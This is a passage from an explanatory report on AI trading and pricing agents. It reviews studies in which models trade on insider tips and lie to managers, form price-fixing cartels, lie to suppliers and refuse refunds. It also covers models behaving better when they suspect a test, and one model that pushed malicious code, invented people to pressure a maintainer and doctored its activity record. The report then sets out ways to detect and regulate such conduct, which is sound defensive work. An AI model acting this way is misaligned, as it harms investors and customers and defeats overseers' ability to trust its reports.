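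In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with seven open models from the Llama, DeepSeek and Gemma families. They used four sets of instructions, ranging from ethical to ruthless, and five kinds of pressure, and ran each combination 100 times. Single agents traded on the tip in 35.4% of runs, and in 31.0% of runs they traded and then lied even under questioning. The 35.4% trading rate is well below GPT-4's, but the models and instructions differed, so it is not evidence that models have become more honest.

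The researchers also split the job among three agents, one to gather information, one to recommend a trade, and one to decide and report. These teams traded on the tip in 68.2% of runs and kept lying about it in 62.2%. Working in a team made the illegal trade about twice as likely, but it hardly changed how often agents kept up the lie after trading, which was 91% of the time for teams and 88% for single agents. Teams may have traded more often because the deciding agent received the tip as part of another agent's recommendation, which made it look like ordinary analysis.

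When the firm's survival was at stake, teams kept up the deception in 87% of runs. With ethical instructions, the figure was still 80%. Training worked better. After Onyame and colleagues trained the models on general examples of honesty, none about insider trading, the rate of illegal trades by teams fell from 68% to 37%. But about four in five of the teams that still traded illegally also kept lying. A further stage, in which a small honest model guided a larger one's answers word by word, cut the 80% deception rate to 3%. These open models are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so the failures and the remedy may not carry over to those.

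### When one agent copies another

Agents may also pick up misconduct from one another. Onyame and colleagues found shared cover stories and matching excuses among the insider-trading teams, which suggests that the deception was a group effort and not one agent's reporting mistake. If a bank lets its agents read one another's past work to learn what succeeds, misconduct might spread well beyond a single team.

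Suppose one agent at such a bank makes an improper trade that earns a profit and passes the firm's checks. Three other agents read the record of each trade, and each has a 40% chance of copying it. On average, 1.2 agents copy each improper trade, which is above the threshold of 1, so the cascade can keep growing. If only two agents read each record, the average would be 0.8 and the copying would eventually die out. The 40% is an assumption, and the real figure would depend on the agents and the task.

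Copying would also complicate an investigation. An investigator who found forty agents making the same improper trade might suspect a dishonest manager, even though one agent had found the trade by accident and the others had copied it.

### Price-fixing and lies over vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built a simulation called Vending-Bench in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. The model finds suppliers, sets prices and answers customers by email, and its score is the money it has at the end. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another.

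In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000 and formed a price-fixing cartel with its rivals, according to Futurism. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 joined fewer cartels but also earned less. But the next model, Claude Fable 5, formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. In one game it planned to sell stock to a competitor, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain".

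In July the company had Claude Opus 5 compete against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes one of their cartels. All three models bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, giving up one cent of its 65-cent margin, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation but told Sol it would not report the price cut to management, because it regarded the cut as competition, not fraud. When Opus 5 matched the $2.14, Sol asked management to fine or disqualify it, but management never intervened in anything.

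TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across its runs and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six games. Sol gave back $655 and won anyway. Opus 5 reasoned in one run that it would save money and effort by not answering customers who wanted refunds, and it saw no clear penalty for this. It also noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed price floors. This was a knowing breach, or close to one, but the models' emails to each other left an open record of the cartel.

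Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers the September models. Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times, rejected it each time, and never took part. But it lied to suppliers. In one run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda but told another supplier it paid $1.00, and that supplier matched the false price. In another, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as a previous distributor's prices.

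Models often misremember figures, so a false statement may be a mistake rather than a lie. Andon Labs counts it as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
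| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented rival quotes and fixed prices in every Arena game |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and made hiding duplicate shipments a policy |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but did not fix prices |

The most honest model in this simulation also earned the most, so misconduct was not necessary for success. Within one family of models, though, honesty sometimes seemed to reduce profits. Opus 5.5 gave up cartels and earned less than Opus 5, as Opus 4.8 had earlier. A developer choosing between versions by profit alone would have picked the ones that fixed prices.

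### Models that suspect a test

When Andon Labs gave the simulation to Claude Fable 5.2 in November, the model suspected that it was being tested and recalled details from the benchmark's paper, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It thought a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and customers' complaints were exam questions. It was partly right, since the designers had deliberately included dishonest suppliers and sudden refund requests. It also placed small orders, bargained weakly and came twelfth.

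This evaluation awareness is now common among the leading models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). A model can consider this and still behave no differently. In its own audits, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity to see whether awareness of a test had affected its choices. It had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema criticizes the company in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) for barely estimating how much better or worse the model behaved as a result.

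In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced cheating by the previous model, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. These results come from a couple of days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls them very tentative. On tasks that looked less like traps, Fable 5.2 also seemed to lie and exploit weak grading about as often as Opus 5.5.

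Suppose a firm tests a trading agent 500 times and sees no breach. If the agent behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test, the firm can be 95% confident that the true breach rate is below about 0.6%. Now suppose the agent suspects a test in 96% of the runs and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 20 runs are evidence of how it behaves on an ordinary trading day, and from 20 clean runs the firm can be 95% confident only that the breach rate is below about 14%. This is close to the worst case, since some models that suspect a test would have behaved well anyway, but the firm can't tell from the results whether its agent is one of them.

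Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 when researchers replayed a serious incident from one of AISI's tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated.

A model that can tell tests from real trading is dangerous because it could behave well only during tests. Suspecting tests everywhere would do no harm if it made the model behave well everywhere. But a trading agent would have plenty of clues to tell the two apart, since a simulated market may contain invented companies, prices that don't match the news, and tips that arrive at suspiciously convenient moments.

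### Temptation, role-play and real markets

Researchers build these scenarios to tempt the model. In the insider-trading test, the tip arrives just when every honest option has failed. In the Arena, management never punishes anyone, and the score counts only money. Brunnermeier says similar experiments show that concealment is possible under conditions designed to bring it out, not how common it is in ordinary use. A bank therefore can't treat the 75% or the 62% as a forecast. The changes in these rates as conditions vary are more informative, because real firms also set profit targets and go through bad quarters.

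Role-play is harder to rule out. Language models learn from text that includes many stories about dishonest traders, and a model that treats the merger tip as fiction may be continuing the story. If so, it might follow the rules when trading real money.

Recent incidents weaken that defence, although they involved hacking rather than trading. In four cases, Anthropic's models broke into real companies' systems during security tests after being wrongly told they were in a simulation with no internet access (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026)). In AISI's test, which deliberately allowed internet access, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project, invented people to pressure the project's maintainer, and edited the record of its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code.

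Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran that test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results with other companies' models and advise evaluators to treat bad conduct as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. It would make little difference to a trading firm whether an agent cheated real investors knowingly or because it had persuaded itself that they were not real.

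The sceptic has a stronger case about how often this happens. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million for closer review after a first scan for signs of internet access, and found no other break-ins as serious as the four. It was looking for break-ins, not false reports to a manager, so the search provides little evidence about trading. In AISI's test, which ran with the usual safeguards against hacking switched off, agents took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs.

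All these examples of AI hiding misconduct come from tests, but a lawsuit filed in California in June 2026 concerns a real market. It accuses Kalibrate, a British company whose pricing software serves petrol stations in more than 70 countries, of helping stations fix prices through AI (Fortune, 2026). The alleged conduct is companies using a shared tool to keep prices up, which is closer to a scheme directed by people than to a program deceiving its owner.

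There is no documented case of an AI system breaking market rules and hiding it on a stock exchange, but gaps in firms' records make this less reassuring. Ren and colleagues note that some language-model agents already trade with real money. If one of them bought shares on an insider tip and told its manager that it had spotted a promising trend, the firm's records would show a legitimate trade if it had saved only the agent's explanation.

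## Detecting collusion and manipulation by AI systems

A trading agent can give its manager a false reason for a trade, but it can't alter the exchange's record of what it ordered. Investigators can search that record for suspicious patterns, as they have long done with human traders. They can also run some checks on an AI that nobody could run on a person, such as copying the program and watching how the copy reacts when a rival cheats.

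### Screening orders and prices

Surveillance software takes in every order, cancellation and trade, with its time and account, and flags suspicious patterns for staff to review. One such pattern is spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. Suppose a trader wants to sell 1,000 shares at a good price. The trader posts orders to buy 50,000 shares just below the market price. Other traders take this for strong demand and bid more. The trader sells them the 1,000 shares and cancels the orders for 50,000. The software flags cases where an account places a large order on one side of the market, trades on the other side and quickly cancels the large order, particularly if the account does this repeatedly.

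A second pattern is self-trading, also called wash trading, in which someone is both buyer and seller, to make a share look more heavily traded than it is. BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, says a transaction can be a sign of manipulation if it doesn't change who ultimately owns the security. So the software checks whether the buyer's and seller's accounts have the same owner.

Neither check depends on how the trader reached a decision, so both can catch a person, a simple program or a language model. But honest trading can look much like manipulation. Market makers cancel most of their orders as prices move, and two programs at one firm can trade with each other by accident.

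Honest trading is also far more common than manipulation, so even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10 million order sequences are manipulative, and a detector catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 0.1% of the honest ones. It would raise 90 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be correct. At 15 minutes per alarm, one person working full time would need more than a year to review them all.

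| Detector | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Catches 100%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 100 | 10,000 | 1.0% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.001% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| First detector, then a second check that catches 90% and wrongly flags 1% | 81 | 100 | 45% |

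Catching every manipulator barely improves the result, while adding a fairly crude second check improves it about fiftyfold. The last row assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both flag frequent cancellations, the second will repeat many of the first one's false alarms.

Counting alarms by trader also helps to find repeat manipulators. If 1,000 traders each send 10,000 of the sequences, an honest trader will trigger about 10 false alarms, while a trader responsible for all 100 manipulative sequences will trigger about 100 alarms. A market maker's honest trading sets off more alarms than a pension fund's, so staff need to compare market makers with each other. Counting is little use for finding someone who manipulated the market once.

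Regulators screen for collusion in a similar way, but they usually examine prices or bids instead of single orders. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) reports that in wholesale electricity markets they look for sudden, lasting shifts, unusually narrow price ranges and several companies holding back capacity together. In public procurement, machine-learning programs analyze how bids are spread and whether firms seem to take turns winning. Researchers have found that programs trained on cartels in one country can work in others, and that some can detect cartels that include only some of the bidders.

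A high score leads to a closer audit because a screen detects unusual prices but not their cause, and collusion is only one possible cause. For example, the over-pruned learners described earlier earned nearly cartel-level profits in noisy markets only because bad luck had led them to avoid large orders.

### Testing whether anyone enforces the cartel

A cartel lasts only if its members expect to lose by cheating. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, test for this directly by cloning a running simulated market, including each agent's history, notes and the random numbers it will draw next. In the clone, they force one agent to cheat for a single period, for example by cutting its price by 10% in a pricing game. They then compare the rival's behaviour in the original and the clone.

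Suppose both firms charge 1.81, and the cheating firm in the clone cuts its price to 1.63. If the rival charges 1.63 in the next period of the clone but stays at 1.81 in the original, it has matched the full cut, so its response is 1. Even a firm that cares only about its current profit will match 0.29 to 0.44 of a rival's cut, because its best price depends on the rival's. Tran and Yu therefore count a response as enforcement only if it is larger than that and cheating is unprofitable.

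Without the shared random numbers, two copies of a language model might diverge by chance. With no forced cheating, copies on the researchers' own servers agreed in 94% to 98% of calls. Copies of OpenAI's models, which the researchers could reach only through the company's interface, agreed in 23% to 45%. The lower agreement made the OpenAI results less precise but didn't bias them towards either conclusion.

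Tran and Yu add three further checks:

- **Placebos** are agents that cannot collude, such as a lone trader or an agent told that only the current period counts. If a placebo also produces cartel-like prices, something other than collusion can explain them.
- **Changes of scale** expose agents that follow a fixed rule. Suppose a firm's cost is 1, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the firm always charges its cost plus 0.5. Its price of 1.50 looks competitive. If the researchers multiply every amount by ten, as if switching to another currency, the competitive price becomes 14.7, but the firm now charges 10.5. A firm that was really responding to its market would have charged ten times as much as before.
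- **Known punishers** show whether the test can detect punishment at all. Language models told to punish price cuts followed them by 1.72 times their size. Some told to punish in a trading market did respond when they could see each other's orders. When one such model could see only the total flow of orders, the test found no clear response. This is a serious limit for exchanges, where orders are usually anonymous.

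#### Results for three kinds of agent

In the pricing game, Q-learners punished a price cut with one 1.3 times as large, and the cheater lost money. This confirms the result that Calvano and colleagues reported in 2020. In a trading market based on Kyle's model, the learners moved 86% of the way from competition to a cartel, but none of them reacted to cheating, and it was profitable. Learners that ignored the future, and so did not fear punishment, restrained their trading even more. The cause was over-pruning, which disappeared when the researchers showed the learners what their other choices would have earned. With less noise in the market, rivals did respond to cheating, but too weakly to make it unprofitable.

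The second group consisted of small language models that Tran and Yu trained by reinforcement learning, and what each model learned depended on the rival it trained against. A model trained against copies of itself learned to ignore its rival and charge a fixed cost plus 0.5, which was close to the competitive price. A model trained against a rival that copied its last price learned to keep prices high, because it lost out when the rival copied its cuts. A third model, trained against a rival that often undercut it, learned to match the cuts.

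Tran and Yu then paired the second and third models with copies of themselves. The table shows one training run of each. The last row shows how a 10% cut changes the cheater's profit over the next several periods, as a share of one period's competitive profit.

| | Trained against a rival that copied its price | Trained against a rival that undercut it |
|---|---|---|
| Price charged by both copies | Twice the cost | Twice the cost |
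| Profit compared with competition | 1.50 times | 1.49 times |
| Response to a 10% price cut | None | Matches it in full |
| Effect of the cut on the cheater's profit | +39% | −18% |

An investigator who saw only prices and profits could not tell these two pairs of models apart. In the first pair, each model had learned to act as if its copy would punish cheating, although the copy would never have done so. Either model could have profited by cheating, but neither tried. In the second pair, a habit of matching prices happened to enforce the cartel. This enforcement was fragile, since it appeared in four of nine training runs and price cuts of up to 5% were profitable even when the rival matched them.

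None of the language models learned by itself to start a price war, though a war would have deterred the undercutting rival and raised profits. The models almost never tried one, with 5 to 23 attempts in about 40,000 replies to a price cut, so training had very little to reward. When the researchers forced some price wars during training, the models learned to start them, but mostly in situations like those where the wars had been forced. Q-learners, which try every price, found the price war in 49 of 50 runs, though they needed 30 times as much experience.

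The last group was language models that had instructions but no extra training. Of the nine that set prices, only OpenAI's GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It matched a 10% cut in full, but reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Most of the others that charged high prices were following rules tied to the specific numbers they were given. In six of seven tests with open models, changing the currency unit changed how far their prices were from the competitive level. None of the uninstructed traders punished cheating, and they earned no more than they would have under competition.

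#### What this means for earlier findings

The evidence that language models punish one another now looks weaker. In the GPT-4 pricing experiment described earlier, Fish and colleagues inferred punishment partly from a statistical link between one firm's price and its rival's previous price. Tran and Yu found such a link even when a model was told to consider only the current period and so had no reason to punish anyone. GPT-4's prices were still too high, but the threat of retaliation may not have been the reason. The German petrol study also left open whether stations punished price cuts.

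Buyers are overcharged whether or not anyone enforces the high price, but the remedy may differ. If nobody enforces it, one firm could end the overcharging by cutting its price and keeping the customers it gains. If the other firms would match every cut, a regulator may have to change the algorithms or the market.

The trained models were very small, with at most 4 billion parameters, and GPT-5.2 is well behind the leading models of late 2026. With only nine runs, the true share of pairs that enforce could be from 14% to 79%. The test also requires a market that can be copied. To test a real trading system, a regulator would have to either build a replica, which a capable model might recognise as a test, or compare similar markets, which would give much less precise answers.

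### Auditing a pricing algorithm from its records

A different kind of audit uses one seller's records and doesn't intervene in the market. It measures *regret*, the extra profit the seller would have made by charging different prices while its rivals' prices stayed the same. A competing seller that learns well ends up with almost no regret, while a cartel member has a lot because it keeps its price high when a cut would immediately earn more.

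*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) gives an example, restated here in dollars, of two shops that sell similar goods. A visitor values each good at anything from $0 to $100, with every amount equally likely, and buys the one whose value exceeds its price by more, or nothing if both prices are above what the visitor thinks the goods are worth. The first shop pays $10 for its good. If both shops charge $66, the first earns $15.80 per visitor on average. It would have earned $17.73 by charging $52 while its rival stayed at $66, so its regret is the difference, $1.93.

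Now suppose the first shop can recognise visitors who value both goods at $50 or less. It offers them a price of $30 and charges everyone else $66.

| First shop's prices, with its rival at $66 | Average profit per visitor |
|---|---|
| $66 for everyone | $15.80 |
| $52 for everyone, the best single price | $17.73 |
| $30 for low-value visitors, $66 for the rest | $17.80 |
| $30 for low-value visitors, $52 for the rest | $19.73 |

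The shop could now truthfully say that no single price would have earned it more, but it is still overcharging most of its visitors and would gain $1.93 by charging them $52. Hartline and colleagues therefore use *calibrated* regret, which compares each price the seller used with the best replacement for that price. Sellers can also respond to shared information without failing this test. Hotels that all raise their prices on busy weekdays are not colluding if each price is the best reply to that day's demand.

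The auditor needs the seller's prices, the probability with which its algorithm chose each one, and its sales. Sales are hard to estimate at prices that most visitors never saw. If the algorithm offers a price of $52 to one visitor in 50, chosen at random, the auditor can multiply the resulting sales by 50 to estimate sales if every visitor had been offered that price. The seller then passes or fails the audit at a chosen level of confidence. Hartline and colleagues show that any algorithm with low regret can collect the necessary data without losing much profit.

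In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) remove their first version's requirement that algorithms try every price. Their method calculates the highest regret that would fit the available data, and a seller passes only if that figure is low. They also show that the weaker test, based on the best single price, is inadequate because a rival can manipulate an algorithm that meets only that standard into charging too much.

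The audit is weakest when the regulator doesn't know the seller's costs. A price of $66 is far too high for a seller that pays $10 for its good, but about right for one that pays $38. Hartline and colleagues give the seller the benefit of the doubt by using whichever cost in a plausible range makes the seller's regret smallest. For a trader, the equivalent of cost is its private estimate of what a share is worth. That estimate can change with every trade, so the method would be harder to use on an exchange.

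Failing the regret audit does not prove collusion, because an algorithm that is bad at setting prices also has regret. Both of Tran and Yu's high-priced pairs should fail, although only one enforced its cartel. The regret audit is therefore better for finding sellers whose prices are too high, and the cloning test is better for finding out why. A regulator could sensibly start with the regret audit, since it needs only one firm's log, and then use the cloning test.

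### Reading what models write

Language models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A person or another model could monitor it and flag plans to cooperate with a rival. This works only if the written reasoning matches what the model does.

Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested whether the stated reasoning of nine language models matched the prices they set over 300 rounds. They first measured whether the factors a model cited as influencing its price, such as its rival's price, helped to predict that price. To do this, they had another model extract causal claims from the reasoning, then compared these with statistical patterns in the prices and sales. They also measured whether each model's stated attitude, competitive or cooperative, agreed with its pricing.

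The table gives results for five of the models. On the collusion scale, 0 is competitive profit, 1 is monopoly profit, and a negative number means the firms earned less than under competition. In the last column, 1 is a perfect match between stated and actual influences.

| Model | Collusion, two firms | Collusion, three firms | Match of influences, two firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
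| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.86 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | −1.57 | 0.67 |

Sonnet 4.5 colluded most and described the influences on its prices poorly, but when it wrote that it meant to cooperate, it usually did. GPT-5 described the influences on its prices most accurately, yet it still kept prices well above the competitive level, and its stated attitude matched its pricing less closely than Sonnet's did. Across the nine models, collusion had no reliable relationship with accurate reasoning, so an auditor who searched for unfaithful reasoning would often miss collusion.

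Lee and Park rightly conclude that monitoring the chain of thought can't be the only safeguard. But their subtitle goes further, saying such monitoring "cannot detect collusion". A monitor that looked for cooperative plans would probably have caught Sonnet 4.5, because it wrote them down.

The measurements also have weaknesses. Lee and Park call a price cooperative if it is higher than the rival's previous price, so two firms that both keep charging the monopoly price count as neutral. They calculate collusion scores from profits alone, but Tran and Yu's results show that high profits can arise without enforcement. The three-firm scores are based on six runs per model, and Sonnet's scores varied widely between runs.

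Tran and Yu found that models often write about punishments they never carry out. Several open models mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses but never retaliated. GPT-5.2 mentioned them in 46% and did retaliate. When the researchers let one model's traders message each other, 79% to 84% of the messages proposed acting together, but none contained a threat and no trader punished cheating. A monitor that flagged such language would therefore produce many false alarms, much like the order screen.

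An agent's statements are more useful alongside records it doesn't control. Ren and colleagues rank evidence about trading agents roughly as a financial auditor would. Records from exchanges and brokers rank highest and the agent's own explanation lowest, with the firm's internal logs, reruns of the decision and inspection of the model's internals in between. Even good logs may not reveal the cause of a failure. On one benchmark they cite, of tasks that groups of agents had failed, the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in only 14.2%.

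### Why regulators need to see across firms

One firm's records can show that its prices or trades make little sense for a firm that is competing, but not who else is involved. In the previous section's example of two funds whose AI systems bought and sold the same share together, each fund's compliance department would see only a short, profitable trade with a reasonable explanation. Someone would have to compare the two funds' orders to see the joint pattern.

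Neither fund has the right to see the other's orders, and sharing them voluntarily could make collusion easier. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes this as a general problem. When agents from different organisations interact, they can cause failures that "no single organisation's controls can reach". The report distinguishes between systems run by one organisation, shared environments with agreed rules, and open networks with nobody in charge. An exchange is the second kind, so it or its regulator can require members to keep and hand over the same records.

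Orders are the easiest part. After the 2010 flash crash, American regulators told exchanges to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, which collects orders for shares and options from across the country's markets. A trail like this can show who ordered what and when, but as Ren and colleagues point out, it no longer explains why once an AI agent makes the decision. To investigate joint conduct by AI systems, a regulator would also need to know:

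- which model and version placed each order, who supplied it, and what instructions and settings it had;
- what information the system received before it traded;
- any messages between agents, including agents at different firms;
- how to rerun the systems together, since a test for enforcement needs both the cheater and its rival.

European rules require investment firms to report a code for the algorithm behind a trade. But each firm chooses its own codes, so a regulator can't tell from the codes whether two funds are using the same supplier's model. A shared register of models would solve this fairly cheaply.

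Messages between agents are important evidence because a scheme can be spread across several agents and days. In the simulated cryptocurrency exchange described earlier, Li and colleagues gave the model that screened orders a list of ten warning signs, including spoofing, wash trading and coordinated trading. But the model received at most five recent messages from the agent placing the order, and none from the agents it was dealing with. Human reviewers had to link messages, orders and account balances over many rounds to reconstruct a scheme. They also distinguished between attempts, attempts followed by the expected change in someone's holdings, and cases with proof that another trader had lost money. A regulator would need to make the same distinctions, because an agent that proposes a scheme in a message may never carry it out.

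More data also means more chances of a false match. A market with 1,000 firms has 499,500 possible pairs, so a test that wrongly flags 0.1% of honest pairs will flag about 500 of them. Many funds buy the same share on the same day because they have read the same news, so similar trading is only a reason to look further. Regulators would do better to start with pairs that also share a supplier, have unusually high regret, or keep making similar trades when there is no news.

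### What regulators have deployed

By late 2026, several financial regulators were using AI to monitor markets. Germany's BaFin added it to its alert and market analysis system in 2024, and its president, Mark Branson, said in 2025 that the results had become more accurate (Reuters, *German financial watchdog*, 2025). South Korea's Financial Supervisory Service announced in August 2026 that it had built its own system to monitor cryptocurrency trading in real time. The system combines generative AI with other machine learning to cover thousands of tokens (Faridi, *South Korea Deploys AI Enabled System To Detect Crypto Market Manipulation*, 2026). Other agencies use AI to monitor traders' exposures and communications (Davis, *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision*, 2026).

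Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has moved more cautiously. In October its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, was considering AI agents that would help staff review cases and spot gaps in intelligence, and leave difficult judgements to people (EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews*).

These systems may well help, but none of the regulators appears to have published how many of its alarms are false. Branson's claim of better accuracy could describe a large improvement or a small one. The announcements also cover finding misconduct in general, and none mentions testing whether AI traders punish one another or measuring their regret. Both methods remain research proposals.

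Staffing will affect how much the new tools can achieve. Michael Selig, who chairs the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, told Congress in April that his agency was using AI and automation to police its markets. A Democratic member said the agency's staff had fallen by 20% since the end of the 2024 fiscal year, and Selig replied that it was running more efficiently than ever, FedScoop reports. In October he was still saying that the agency was building the AI (Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*). With a fifth fewer people to review alarms, the agency would gain more from a system that reduced false alarms than from one that found a few more suspicious trades.

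## Preventing manipulation through law and market design

Even if a regulator shows that two funds' AI traders keep their orders small and punish each other for trading more, it may have nobody to charge. Competition authorities normally have to prove that rivals made an agreement, and American prosecutors in a spoofing case have to prove that someone placed orders intending to cancel them. Learning programs can do the same harm without anyone agreeing to it or intending it.

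### The agreement and intent problem

The Sherman Act bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. European competition law also bans looser "concerted practices", but these normally involve some contact between the firms. Both allow a firm to watch its rivals' prices and respond on its own, since no court could sensibly order it to ignore them. The pricing programs in Calvano's experiment did only that and still earned cartel-like profits. Protection may be weaker still on American stock exchanges, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007) that competition law gives way where it would clash with securities regulation.

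Congress banned spoofing in futures markets in 2010, defining it as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". In 2015 a jury convicted Michael Coscia, the first trader found guilty under the ban. Coscia had used a program to trade, and its programmer testified that Coscia wanted large orders that would act as a decoy. If the program had discovered the trick through reinforcement learning, no programmer could have given that evidence of intent. A separate American rule against manipulative schemes in commodities also covers reckless conduct, so a firm that knew its program might learn to spoof and did nothing could still be liable.

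The EU's Market Abuse Regulation depends much less on anyone's state of mind. An order counts as manipulation if it is likely to give a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price, or to hold a price at an artificial level. The trader can defend the order by showing a legitimate reason and an accepted market practice. Intent matters mainly for criminal charges, which come under a separate directive.

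The table applies these rules to four cases. The last three rows are predictions, because courts have had little chance to rule on programs that learn.

| Conduct | Competition law | US ban on spoofing | EU Market Abuse Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A manager tells a program to spoof | Not relevant | Illegal | Illegal |
| A program learns by itself to spoof | Not relevant | Hard to prove without a person's intent | Very likely illegal |
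| Programs learn to inflate a bubble together | No agreement to prove | Does not apply, because the orders are meant to trade | Possibly illegal, if the price counts as artificial |
| Programs learn to hold back orders together | No agreement to prove | Does not apply | Probably legal, because every order is genuine |

### New laws on pricing algorithms

American lawmakers have started with the easier case of competitors who use the same pricing software. The California Legislature's *AB 325* (2025) covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitor data to influence prices. Since January 2026 it has been illegal to use or distribute one as part of a conspiracy, or to coerce someone into adopting its recommended price. Lawmakers dropped an earlier draft's ban on algorithms that use competitors' nonpublic data, according to Morgan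 Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025). A violation still requires conspiracy or coercion, so the law may not forbid anything new in practice, according to Mondaq's *California passes broad limits on common pricing algorithms* (2025).

The more important change may be that a plaintiff in California can now begin a case by describing facts that make a conspiracy plausible, without having to rule out that the firms acted independently. Federal courts often dismiss such cases, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. Early dismissal is especially damaging when the defendant uses AI, because the company holds the instructions, settings and logs that could prove the case.

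New York's rent-setting law, which the New York State Senate published as *Agreements to not compete with respect to residential rental dwelling units* (2025), applies to software that collects rents, supply levels or lease dates from two or more landlords, analyses them and recommends terms. The law treats a landlord who follows the recommendations "knowingly or with reckless disregard" as having made an unlawful agreement, even without proof of an actual agreement. The text does not require the data to be private. Read literally, it might even cover a program that one landlord uses to analyse rivals' advertised rents. According to Foley & Lardner's *How Companies Can Roll With NY's New Algorithmic Pricing Rules* (2025), this is the first state law to bar setting rents by algorithm, and several lawsuits are challenging New York's pricing laws on constitutional and other grounds.

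The best-known case of this kind involved RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents. The US Justice Department alleged that the software relied on private data from competing landlords and included features that limited rent cuts. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using competitors' private data to recommend rents, train its models only on private data at least 12 months old, and redesign those features. A court-appointed monitor would check that it complied. The proposal contained no financial penalty or finding of wrongdoing, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie in *United States DOJ settles RealPage case* (2025).

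A federal court approved settlements that pay renters for their claims against RealPage and large landlords (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). Several states are still pursuing RealPage and reject its argument that its deal with the Justice Department ends their claims, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

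The 12-month delay makes sense because a cartel has to notice cheating quickly. If a landlord quietly cut rents in March, the private lease data available to the software would not show it until the following March. But none of these measures would affect the two learning traders in Dou and colleagues' simulations, which shared no pricing service and had little information beyond the market price.

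### Who is liable when an agent acts

A human trader who breaks a limit risks dismissal or prosecution. As Brunnermeier points out, an AI system has no career or savings to lose. It responds only to its objective, training, information and constraints, so any penalty has to fall on a person or company that can change them.

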